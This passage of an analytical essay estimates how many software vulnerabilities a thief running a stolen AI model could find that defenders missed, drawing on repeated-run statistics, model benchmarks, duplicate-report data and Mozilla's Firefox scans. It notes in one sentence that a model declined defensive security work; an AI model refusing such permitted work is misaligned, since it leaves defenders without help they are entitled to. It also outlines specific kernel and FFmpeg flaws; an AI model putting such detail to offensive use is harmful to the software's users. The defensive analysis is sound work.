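For Luna's second run, this is 2,644 × 0.541 / 1.254, or 1,141 new findings. For the third run, multiplying that by 1.541 / 2.254 gives 780. Each fraction is closer to 1 than the last, so new findings fall more slowly with each run.

The formula gives the observed total of 7,472 findings for the first ten runs, but this is a weak test because Paina and colleagues fitted the formula to those same runs. It also gives 5,680 findings after five runs, compared with an actual 5,689.

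If σ were zero, the number of new findings per run would eventually become inversely proportional to the number of runs already made. This is Anderson's K/t rule, which fit the Pillow runs. Luna's new findings per run fall more slowly.

### What the thief would have left

Paina and colleagues didn't work out what this would mean for a defender and a thief, so the figures below are new calculations from their fit for Luna. As before, the expected number of bugs the thief finds that the defender missed equals the expected number the defender would have added by making the thief's runs as well.

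| Defender's runs | Thief's runs | Thief's findings | Share the defender missed | Leftover findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,644 | 43% | 1,141 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,644 | 10% | 275 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,644 | 2% | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 7,472 | 29% | about 2,180 |
| 100 | 100 | about 16,700 | 25% | about 4,200 |
| 100 | 10 | 7,472 | 7% | about 530 |
| 10 | 100 | about 16,700 | 58% | about 9,800 |

When both sides search equally hard, the share of the thief's findings that the defender missed falls from 43% to 29% and then to 25% as the runs increase. Over many runs, the total number of findings grows roughly as r^σ, where r is the number of runs. *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (2011) works out this result with exact constants. For Luna, doubling the number of runs therefore multiplies the total by 2^0.287, or 1.22. The share that the defender missed tends towards 2^σ − 1, which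 is about 22% for Luna and 20% for Muse Spark.

The number of leftover findings keeps growing even as their share falls from 43% to 25%, because the total number of findings grows faster than the share shrinks. In the earlier invented codebase with 200 bugs, equal additional searching by both sides helped the thief only up to 14 runs each. With Luna's fit, it helps the thief for as long as both sides keep searching.

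The leftover share is smaller when the defender makes more runs than the thief. If the defender always makes ten times as many, the share tends towards 11^σ − 10^σ, or about 5%. It falls slowly, and is still 10% when the defender has made ten runs and the thief one. If the thief makes ten times as many runs as the defender, the share tends towards 51%.

The number of findings grows slowly with extra searching. A defender who has made ten runs would need about 71 to double it. Cutting the number of findings left for a thief making a single run by a factor of ten, from 275 to about 27, would take the defender roughly 260 runs.

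But one Luna run over all 20 projects, about 1.1 million lines of code in total, cost only $15. Handling the results costs far more. The ten runs cost about $150, and Paina and colleagues then spent $1,007 merging duplicate findings. Checking each finding with their panel cost 86 cents, so checking all 7,472 would cost about $6,400, and maintainers would still have to fix the real ones. A thief, however, can stop checking after finding something usable.

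### How far ten runs can be trusted

The table's hundred-run rows are extrapolations, and they carry the same risk as ecologists' predictions of how many unseen species a longer expedition would find. According to *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), a method that has to work in the worst case can predict reliably only up to about log n times the original sample size, where n is the number of observations. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) also gives a log n limit.

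Luna's ten runs produced 27,737 findings before merging. The natural logarithm of that number is about 10, so on a rough reading, predictions for another hundred runs, ten times as many, are near the limit. The stable-beta fit extrapolates further only by assuming that rarer findings follow the same curve as the ones in the data.

Ten runs provide almost no information about findings with a reporting probability below one in a thousand. If the tail stopped there, the fitted curve would give a pool of about 26,500 findings, and ten runs would turn up only about 115 fewer than if the tail were endless. That difference would be very hard to detect in these data. But a defender could find nearly everything in 5,000 runs if the tail stopped there, at a search cost of about $75,000, while no number of runs would be enough if it were endless.

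The failure of two fixed-pool models shows that any limit on the supply of bugs lies well beyond ten runs, but it doesn't prove that the supply is endless.

Matching errors could also create part of the tail. Paina and colleagues used an AI model to decide whether two findings were the same bug, and in a test it missed about 2% of the true matches. A missed match can make an old finding look new. The formula predicts that after a hundred runs only 2% of a run's findings will be new, so these errors could be as common as real discoveries.

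### The tail can't all be real

A program of fixed size contains a finite number of bugs. Paina and colleagues point out that if the list of distinct findings keeps growing without limit, nearly all the later additions must be false alarms. If a program has U real bugs and the list has K distinct findings, with K larger than U, then at least a fraction 1 − U/K of the findings are false.

Nobody knows the value of U. Paina and colleagues used the timing of fixes over the 18 months to try to estimate how many of the January bugs maintainers would eventually fix. Three curves fitted the data fairly well, implying totals of about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000. If the true number of bugs were 13,000, Luna's list would exceed it by the 48th run, even if every finding up to then had been real. If it were 748,000, that would take tens of millions of runs. Neither total is an upper limit on the number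 of real bugs, since maintainers may never notice or bother to fix many of them.

AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that security bugs are clearly finite but that discovery is "nowhere near the saturation point". AISLE has a commercial interest in that second claim. The claim is compatible with Mozilla's view that defects are finite, because a finite supply can be far too large to use up.

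The number of real findings in the tail matters more to a thief than the tail's length, but the panel's verdicts don't settle that number. The panel rejected about 11% of the Luna findings on which it reached a verdict, and by the fitted formula, about 11% of one run's findings appear in none of the other nine. The rare findings could therefore all be false alarms without contradicting the 89% validity rate.

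The maintainers' fixes are better evidence. A single Muse Spark run found 15.9% of the 2,457 known bugs on average, and the five runs together found 26.7%. A defender who did one of those runs would therefore have missed about 265 bugs that a thief who did the other four would have found. Maintainers later fixed all of them, so they are very unlikely to be false alarms.

The extra findings contained proportionally fewer known bugs. Five Muse Spark runs produced 1.96 times as many findings as one run but only 1.68 times the recall. The first run found about five known bugs per hundred findings, and the other four added about 3.6 per hundred extra findings. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that, for Pillow, more findings from repeated runs need not bring proportionally more vulnerabilities. The Luna data fit this pattern, since findings that appeared in all ten runs matched known bugs 10.5%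 of the time, compared with 7% for a single run. Applying the table's 29% to real bugs would probably overstate a thief's advantage, but the correct figure isn't close to zero.

### From bugs to vulnerabilities

PROBE covers bugs in general, and very few of them would help an attacker. Its three categories closest to security are missing output escaping (which can let an attacker's text run as code), weak credential checks and missing limits on resource use. Together they make up under 2% of the models' findings. If the leftovers had the same share, the 2,180 findings from ten runs each would include about 40 such bugs across the 20 projects. This is a crude guess, because many of the 40 would be harmless and other categories can also contain vulnerabilities.

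PROBE's languages, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, are memory-safe, which means they normally stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is supposed to use. Much of the software that attackers most want to break into, including operating systems and browsers, is written largely in C and C++, which lack this protection. PROBE's numbers can't show whether memory bugs have a longer or a shorter tail.

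Snyk's tests did cover security findings. Going by the counts from Tal and colleagues, two runs shared about 54% of the findings that Snyk's own scanner hadn't listed. That is close to Luna's 57%, but again, many of the rare findings may have been false alarms.

Fuzzing provides better evidence on real faults, because a crash is hard to dispute. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs to test how the same random searcher performs with more machines. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines again for each additional bug. This is roughly what the K/t rule predicts.

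Their main example resembles the stolen-model problem. A defender fuzzes with 2.5 million machines for a month, a hundred times as many as before, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more bugs, and that one with 5 million would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one. The second estimate looks too low. If a hundredfold increase in machines yields five bugs, doubling them should yield 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 bugs. The 15% seems to be the chance of finding each of the five, so the chance of finding at least one would be closer to half.

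This slow growth can't continue forever either. Böhme and Falk counted vulnerabilities in 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, so the fuzzers couldn't have found more than 25. As with Luna, a curve that fits well over the tested range doesn't show how many vulnerabilities there are to find.

### What a bound would need

To put an upper limit on the number of vulnerabilities left for a thief to find, a defender would need to run the thief's model repeatedly on the code that needs protecting. The defender would also need to have every finding checked, including those that came up only once, and count only the real vulnerabilities. No published experiment does all of this.

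Lists of known vulnerabilities aren't a substitute for counting everything a model can find. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tests models on real flaws from one organisation, with 40 cases in one set and 49 in another. With so few cases, a handful can move the results by several percentage points. The cases also come from bug bounties, hired testers and the organisation's own engineers, who each tend to find certain kinds of flaw. The benchmark measures how many known flaws a model finds, but it doesn't measure whether the model's other findings are real, and a defender would need to count those.

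A defender who has run the model repeatedly and checked its findings could use the Good-Turing estimate to predict how many new vulnerabilities a single run by the thief would find. The estimate is the number of vulnerabilities found in exactly one run, divided by the total number of runs. Later runs find fewer new vulnerabilities on average, so multiplying the estimate by the number of runs the thief makes gives an upper limit on the expected number of vulnerabilities the thief would find that the defender missed. This limit depends on the thief's budget and assumes that the thief uses the same settings as the defender.

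Suppose a defender makes 100 runs and fixes every vulnerability found, each of which turned up in at least two runs. That is an excellent result, but it could be luck. At 95% confidence, the expected number of vulnerabilities found in only one run could still be as high as three, or 0.03 per run. A thief could then expect to find at most 0.3 leftover vulnerabilities in ten runs, or 30 in a thousand. To lower the limit for a thousand runs to 0.3, the defender would need 10,000 runs with the same result.

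## What happens when defender and thief run different models

Few defenders will have the thief's model. A developer may offer its strongest model only to selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and the models it sells to everyone else may refuse to help. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), a test of scanning ability from the web-hosting company Vercel, left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the model declined security work, even for defence. Most defenders will therefore search with a weaker, older or rival model, and the bugs it misses will remain for the thief to find.

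### Refinding 95 bugs with cheap models

AISLE, which sells AI-based vulnerability detection, built *HoF-Bench* from 95 vulnerabilities that its scanner had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. These 95 can stand in for the bugs a thief's model would find. The ten inexpensive models that AISLE tested on them can stand in for the defenders' models. Five have downloadable weights, and five come from OpenAI's and Google's cheaper ranges.

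Each model made four passes over the code for each bug, using the same harness. The researchers told the models which files to examine, between one and seven per bug, but not what was wrong with them. An AI judge gave credit only for findings that matched the original report on code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

| Defender's search | Bugs refound | Bugs left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
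| Weakest model, four passes | 38 | 57 |
| Best model (GPT-5.6 Luna), four passes | 65 | 30 |
| One pass from each of the four best models | 68 on average | 27 |
| All ten models, four passes each | 84 | 11 |

These counts come from runs in which the model first got a short briefing on the software's purpose and entry points. Adding the runs without a briefing raises the total for all ten models to 85. On average, one pass found 68% of what the same model found in four passes. If that holds for Luna, a defender who ran it once would find about 44 of the 95, leaving more than half for the thief.

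Nine of the 11 bugs that every model missed are in C. The best model refound 28 of the 45 C bugs, and the median model refound 14. At least one model refound each of the 24 JavaScript bugs. AISLE's researchers suspect that a JavaScript or PHP flaw is usually visible within the file, while a C flaw often depends on conditions that build up over many function calls elsewhere.

Real defenders would probably do worse, because nobody would tell them which files to read. But the harness kept at most five findings per pass, which may have left out some bugs the models found. The vulnerabilities were also public, so some of them could have been in a model's training data.

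All of the researchers worked for or with AISLE, and the result suits the company. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that the advantage in finding bugs lies in the system around the model, not the model itself. But the researchers published their data and raw results, so others can check them.

### Why mixing models helps

The formula for leftover bugs used one detection probability per bug. With several models, each bug needs one for each of them. *HoF-Bench* includes a simple statistical model of these probabilities, which gives scanner i a strength θ_i and bug j a difficulty δ_j. The chance p that the scanner finds the bug in one pass then follows from

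log(p / (1 − p)) = α + θ_i − δ_j

where α sets the level for an average scanner and an average bug. If strength and difficulty were all that mattered, two equally strong scanners would have the same chance of finding any given bug. Replacing a second pass of one with a pass of the other would gain nothing.

That version predicted the results much less well than a Beta-Binomial version, in which p is only an average and the actual chance varies with each pairing of scanner and bug. A parameter κ controls how much it varies. A scanner that misses a bug once is then more likely to miss it again than p alone would suggest, because the miss is a sign that this scanner is bad at finding this bug.

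For example, suppose p is 50% and each scanner's actual chance of finding the bug is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Four passes by one scanner would then all miss the bug 20% of the time, compared with 6% (0.5^4) for one pass by each of four different scanners.

The measured gain is much smaller. One pass from each of the four models found 68 bugs, while four passes from Luna found 65. Luna was the strongest of the four, so the mixture replaced three of its passes with passes from weaker models. The researchers also picked the four best models after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the mixture's result. The cost saving is more convincing. Twelve passes split across three cheap models found 70 bugs for $66, compared with $128 for the four Luna passes.

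SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports a similar pattern on a financial app and a voting app. A small Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 and reported some that no other model did. SRLabs concluded that no single model finds everything.

### One generation behind

A thief who steals a new model may face defenders who are still using the previous one. Ubl and Dodds tested several generations of models on 50 files with 231 known flaws, and took the median of three runs. At their highest settings, GPT-5.6 Sol found 71 of the flaws and the older GPT-5.5 found 41. Claude Opus 5 found 65 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 found 13.

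These counts limit how much the models' findings can overlap. Even if the newer model found every flaw the older one did, a typical GPT-5.5 run would cover at most 41 of Sol's 71 flaws (58%), and an Opus 4.8 run at most 20% of those Opus 5 found. More runs of the older models would raise both figures, though probably not to 100%.

The 20% may be due more to Opus 4.8 itself than to its age. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* compares models on bugs that other AI tools had reported in a web application. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 found 89% of these bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, and Opus 4.8 found 46%, although Opus 4.8 is newer than Sonnet 4.6 and from a more expensive line. Hacktron sells security testing, and Vercel sells the gateway its benchmark uses to reach the models, but neither has an obvious reason to want Opus 4.8 to do badly.

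### Refinding what Mythos found

Harder bugs are a tougher test of what a defender without the best model would miss. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Public evidence tied all six to Claude Mythos Preview, although for some of the FFmpeg flaws the link is an inference. For each flaw, they gave each model the file or files containing it and three attempts to find it.

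GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, and those successes covered two of the six flaws. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time it tried and one of the FFmpeg flaws twice. While working on the FFmpeg flaw, it also came across a third flaw from the set in the same file. Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, found nothing.

The FreeBSD flaw is the most direct of the six. The program copies data into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits, and the attacker controls the length. Another flaw is in FFmpeg's code for H.264 video, which numbers the slices of a picture and uses the value 65,535 to mark an empty entry in a table. If a video has enough slices, a real slice gets that number and later checks go wrong. Each line of the code looks harmless by itself. All nine attempts to find this flaw failed, as did all nine attempts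 on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

The scores for two of the models are weak evidence of what defenders had in May 2026. David and Gervais call one model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. The Kimi K2 they used was a preview version from July 2025.

The test also limited each searcher to one finding, 15 minutes and 30 tool calls. The models usually settled quickly on some other plausible flaw in the same file. A defender would let the model keep going and report everything it found, so the true coverage should be higher than two in six.

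Other tests using bugs that Mythos had found gave similar results. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", tried many models on nine of these bugs, again telling them which file to examine. Among the models that completed all nine tests, the best found four bugs. Only Claude Opus seemed able to find one hard bug, until a small Gemma model found it in a run repeated because of a software crash. When each model gets only one run, a failure can easily be bad luck.

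Whether a model finds a flaw depends heavily on how much code it has to read. In AISLE's April 2026 test, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reviews, the models saw only the relevant piece of code. All eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw, and one recognized the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models whole files containing two of the Mythos flaws, and none found either flaw without very revealing hints. Both companies had a product to defend (Semgrep sells code scanning), but their results are compatible. Semgrep's test is closer to the real task because a defender has to search whole files.

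None of these studies ran Mythos under the same conditions, and it might also miss the OpenBSD flaw most of the time. Anthropic had an incentive to publicize its most impressive finds, so these bugs are probably harder to find than the typical bug a thief would find with Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes a huge spike in reported vulnerabilities at companies using Mythos Preview, but calls the model's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities unclear.

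The results fit reasonably well with AISLE's benchmark. GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws that David and Gervais used, or 33%. All six are in C code, and the median cheap model refound 31% of AISLE's bugs in C code.

### One issue in 121

For both AISLE's bugs and the Mythos bugs, researchers started with one list and tested how much of it other models could find. Echo, which sells secured versions of open-source software, instead compared the full lists from three strong models: Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) carries Echo's press release about the test.

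The models used the same harness to search two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, all widely used, and produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and findings in code an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

The three filtered lists have 143 entries in total (100 + 2 × 20 + 3). If the thief runs one of the models and the defender runs another, the defender finds on average 16% of what the thief finds. A defender who ran both of the other models would find 30%.

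But Echo ran each model only once per project, according to Echo researcher Yuval Saggie in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026). Some of the disagreement must therefore come from ordinary variation between runs. For example, one flaw that only Mythos found lets an attacker crash a server with 512 bytes of bad input. Saggie said that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and that GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have behaved differently on a second run.

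The repeated runs from earlier studies give an idea of how much three runs of a single model would disagree.

| Three runs | Found in only one run | Found in all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from the fitted formula | 51% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on Caliptra | at least 69% | at least 19% |
| Echo's three different models | 83% | 1% |

A large share of findings will therefore normally appear in only one run, even when every run uses the same model. Cloudflare, which operates a large part of the web's infrastructure, likewise found that one run of its bug-hunting tool caught only about half of what several runs caught together.

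The 1% is harder to explain by chance. At the rates in the first two rows, at least 23 of Echo's 121 issues should have been on all three lists. Echo's filter doesn't fully explain it either. Before filtering, all three models had flagged eight of the same issues. If Echo had kept all eight, they would still have made up only 6% of Echo's list.

Run-to-run noise accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the disagreement between Echo's models. Those models disagree on 84% of findings, while two runs of Luna disagree on 43% and two runs of gpt-5-mini on Pillow disagree on about 24%. The estimate is loose because the models, code and harnesses all differ. Running each of Echo's three models a second time would give a much better one.

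Many of the 121 issues may be of no use to a thief. The models rated 55 of them High or Critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Thirteen exploits didn't work and 11 did less harm than the model had predicted, which left 31 issues. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits, so one of the models being compared was also used to check the others' findings. The 1 in 121 figure is for the whole list, not for the 31 issues a thief would want most.

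Outsiders can't yet repeat the test because Echo is withholding the projects' names until it has finished disclosing the flaws to their maintainers (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Echo also has a commercial interest in low overlap, since it sells Echo Frontier, a product that searches with several models at once.

### Where models agree

The PROBE results on ordinary bugs seem to point the other way. Paina and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the start-up LogicStar took the bugs that maintainers later fixed and grouped them by how many of nine Luna runs had found them. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that no Luna run found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine found. Picking bugs at random within each type would have given 12% to 17% in every group. So a bug that is easy for one model is usually easy for others too.

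Both results can be true because such easy bugs make up a small part of any list. Only about 22% of one run's findings would appear in all nine runs, according to the formula fitted to Luna's runs. Another model would probably find most of those, and far fewer of the rest.

In Echo's projects, the easy part may be smaller still, because people had studied those libraries for years and had presumably fixed most of the flaws that any competent searcher would notice. This could also explain why Echo's filter rejected seven of the eight issues that all three models flagged. In well-kept code, the issues that every model notices may mostly be odd-looking behaviour that the maintainers intended.

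The harness also affects which bugs a model finds. In PROBE, every model had to go through every group of files, so none could miss a bug by never opening the file.

PROBE also allows a rough estimate of what a defender would miss by using a different model from the thief's. Luna found 7.6% of the 2,457 known bugs in a typical run, and nine runs together probably found no more than a fifth. That leaves at least 1,950 bugs that no Luna run found. If a thief's single run of another model found 5% of those, it would find about 100 bugs that the defender's nine Luna runs had missed. That is roughly a third of the thief's total, since the other models found about 310 known bugs per run on average.

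If the thief also ran Luna, the share of bugs missed would be about 11% or less. Part of the difference is because most of the other models were stronger than Luna and found more bugs per run.

This limits the case for mixing models. In AISLE's benchmark, a mixture did slightly better than the best single model against a list from a different scanner. If a thief is known to hold a particular model, a defender with access to that model should probably run it first, and many times. Defenders without access can run several rival models, which should catch most of the easy bugs but will miss more of the harder ones.

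## Duplicate reports and repeated scans in real projects

In tests, two searches shared between about 16% of their findings (two of Echo's three models) and 79% (two runs of gpt-5-mini on Pillow). Maintainers of popular software now receive reports from many outsiders who scan the same code with the same few models, which is an uncontrolled version of the same experiment. Duplicate reports give some idea of how often separate searchers find the same flaw, and projects that several models have scanned over several months give some idea of whether the flaws are running out.

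### A third of Samba's bugs

When someone reports a flaw privately, the maintainers often agree to an embargo, a period of secrecy while they prepare a fix. In an April 2026 thread on an open-source security mailing list, Lang wrote that Red Hat was getting reports of the same flaw from several independent groups within one embargo, all of them using language models (Lang 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the kernel project was getting duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH 2026).

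Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, a program for sharing files between Windows and other systems, gave the only number in the thread. He estimated in May that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once.

Bagnall's figure for Samba is higher than any of the rates from before AI, though Bugcrowd's 28.1% for its second tier of flaws came close. Herr and colleagues found 12.7% across their four products. At the rate in the Chromium data, a flaw would have needed about a year to reach a one-in-three chance of a second report. Bagnall didn't say how long Samba's flaws stay open to a second report, and his figure is his impression as a maintainer rather than a count.

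He added that each invalid report so far seemed to be invalid in its own way. If the same is true elsewhere, findings that turn up only once are more likely to be false alarms than findings that recur, and counting a thief's leftover findings overstates their value. Echo's results suggest the opposite, since its filter rejected seven of the eight issues that all three models had flagged. But Echo compared the models' raw output, whereas Samba receives reports that people have chosen to send, and people may drop the more obvious false alarms first.

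Linux gets so many duplicate reports that its developers changed their procedures. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining in May of "enormous duplication" that had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* attributes the duplicates to researchers running the same AI tools on the same code. The parts of Torvalds's complaint that the two outlets quote include no figures. He pointed people reporting bugs to new rules for handling such reports in public.

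Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has published more about his project's reports than almost anyone, but he has not published a duplicate rate. His slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) cover duplicates in a single remark that more than one person runs the same tools. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and the posts around it, Stenberg expected unusually many duplicates when the team resumed, because different people would have found the same flaws during the pause.

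### Treating AI-found flaws as public

Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, started the mailing-list thread by saying he was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with a language model, because others could easily find them too. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed and argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already known.

Keeping a flaw secret limits how many people can work on the fix, which may delay it. Maintainers accept this to keep the flaw from attackers, but they can't see who else has run the same tool. The next person to find the flaw may be honest and send a duplicate report, or may be an attacker who uses it against users while the maintainers are still keeping it secret. Bachmeyer concluded that projects should refuse the embargo and fix such flaws in public.

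Valsorda (2026) reached much the same view in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. When he led the security team for Google's Go programming language, he taught new colleagues that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment because they brought rare insight and gave the team time to ship a fix. He now argues that maintainers and attackers can both get that insight from a model, and that attackers probably have the same trouble telling real flaws from false alarms. He concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, but he expects open models to catch up within one to three months.

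This is defensible as a rule for maintainers, since it only requires that enough flaws are known for secrecy to do more harm than good. But it overstates how many flaws are already known. Bagnall estimates that about two-thirds of Samba's valid bugs had been reported only once. One run of Luna missed 43% of what another run of the same model reported, and findings from different models overlap less.

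Since October 26, 2026, Stenberg's project, curl, has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in its public issue tracker and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg made the change because the team was overloaded, not because he believed attackers already knew about the flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, he admits that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

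Even if Bachmeyer and Valsorda are right, their argument gives little reassurance about a stolen model. They address the share of reported flaws that an attacker could also find, but the risk from a stolen model depends on what share of the flaws an attacker finds have been reported. Attackers could know about every flaw in Samba's inbox and still have a hundred more that nobody has sent in.

ROI AI (2026), a participant in the thread posting from a company's sales address, doubted that duplicates were common. ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. ROI AI also objected to handling reports in public, arguing that it would put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer bad AI-written reports, so the lack of objections proves little.

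If a third of a project's bugs get two reports each and the rest get one, a quarter of all reports are repeats. A dozen reports picked at random would then include no repeats only about 3% of the time (0.75^12). ROI AI's experience is some evidence that this project gets fewer duplicates than Samba, assuming its maintainers tell people when their reports are duplicates. But it comes from one reporter on one project, while Lang, Kroah-Hartman and Bagnall see reports from everybody.

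### What a second report can't show

A high duplicate rate doesn't mean any two searchers would find the same bugs. Suppose 1,000 people each scan a program once, and each scan has a 0.2% chance of finding a certain bug. The maintainers will get two reports of it on average, and they have a 59% chance of getting at least two. Yet a thief who scanned the program once would almost certainly miss it. To estimate the detection probability from duplicates, maintainers would need to know how many people had searched. Stenberg says that countless people and AI tools probe curl every day, but that the project doesn't know how many there are or who they are.

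Some of those people aren't searching independently either. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces a set of flaws, an "army" of researchers feeds them to AI models to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. If two researchers report the same related bug, they may have found it only because they started from the same announcement. A thief can follow those announcements too, but such duplicates don't show that two independent searches would find the same bugs.

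Duplicates also come mainly from software that many people scan, such as Linux, Samba and curl. A municipal billing system that nobody has scanned gets no duplicates, and a thief could be the first to find all of its flaws. Within a popular program, the bugs reported more than once are mostly the ones that are easier to find. Bachmeyer took repeated reports as a sign that a bug was "low-hanging fruit".

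The flaws that matter most for a stolen model produce no duplicate reports. A bug that only one outsider reports may be one that nobody else would find for years, or one that several attackers already use. Duplicate counts can't distinguish these cases, which was also true of bug bounties before AI.

### Firefox from 22 to 271 and beyond

Firefox is the best-documented case for judging whether a thorough search leaves any bugs to find. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 distinct reports, so about one report in five was a vulnerability.

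Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. It first used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain a web page that has taken over part of the browser. After getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla switched to that model, and the first evaluation found the 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

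Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271, the April total includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found internally. Roughly a third of those 111 were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other models in the same harness, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing.

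The finds continued after April.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 22 | Opus 4.6, two weeks of scanning |
| April | 271 | Mythos Preview, fixes in Firefox 150 |
| April | 423 | All security fixes, including the 271 |
| September | 76 | Vulnerabilities in one set of advisories |
| October | 167 | Security fixes in Firefox 159 |
| November | 81 | Found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber |

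Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), the source of the September figure, reports that Mozilla gave almost half of the 76 vulnerabilities its most serious ratings. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI's tools helped find the 167 from October. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated the 81 high severity. Some of the 81 may be among the 167, so the two counts shouldn't be added together.

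The counts in the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found itself under a few CVE numbers, so Firefox 150's advisory had only 41 entries for several hundred bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each such bug now gets its own advisory, and warn that CVE counts alone are a poor measure of security. Firefox also moved to faster releases in September, which leaves less time for fixes to build up between releases.

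The number of fixes also depends on how much time developers have to make them. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring campaign. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier. If the models find bugs faster than the team can fix them, the monthly count of fixes could stay level while the backlog grows.

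The published figures show that Firefox still had serious flaws to find months after the Mythos Preview scan, but not whether there were fewer than before.

### Can defenders find them all?

When Mozilla announced the 271 bugs, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that the finds would eventually end. He starts with why attackers used to have the advantage. Fuzzers and other automatic tools found some bugs, but only skilled people could find the rest. A defender couldn't afford to have such people read every line of a browser's code, whereas an attacker could have them spend months looking for a single bug.

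Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview closes this gap, because its team has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. The team also hasn't seen the model find a bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Holley doesn't expect future models to reveal entirely new kinds of flaws, because programmers limited Firefox's complexity by building it from separate parts so that people could reason about whether it works. Defenders can find all the bugs if the number is finite and finding them is cheap.

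Holley's conclusion depends on the code staying comprehensible to people, which becomes less certain as AI writes more of it.

A finite supply of bugs can still outlast any realistic search, so the argument depends more on the claim that the model can find every category of bug. But a model that can find every category can still miss most individual bugs in any one run. A typical run of Gemini 3.8 Flash on Caliptra missed most of the bugs that five runs found together. The team could understand all the bugs it saw, which is unsurprising because a bug that nobody understood would have been hard to confirm.

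Mozilla's engineers were more cautious two weeks later, writing that they "haven't bottomed" out on Firefox's hidden bugs, though they were pleased with the direction. The 81 bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found later are consistent with that. They mean that defenders hadn't reached the outcome Holley predicted by November, but they don't refute his prediction, which was about where defenders would eventually end up.

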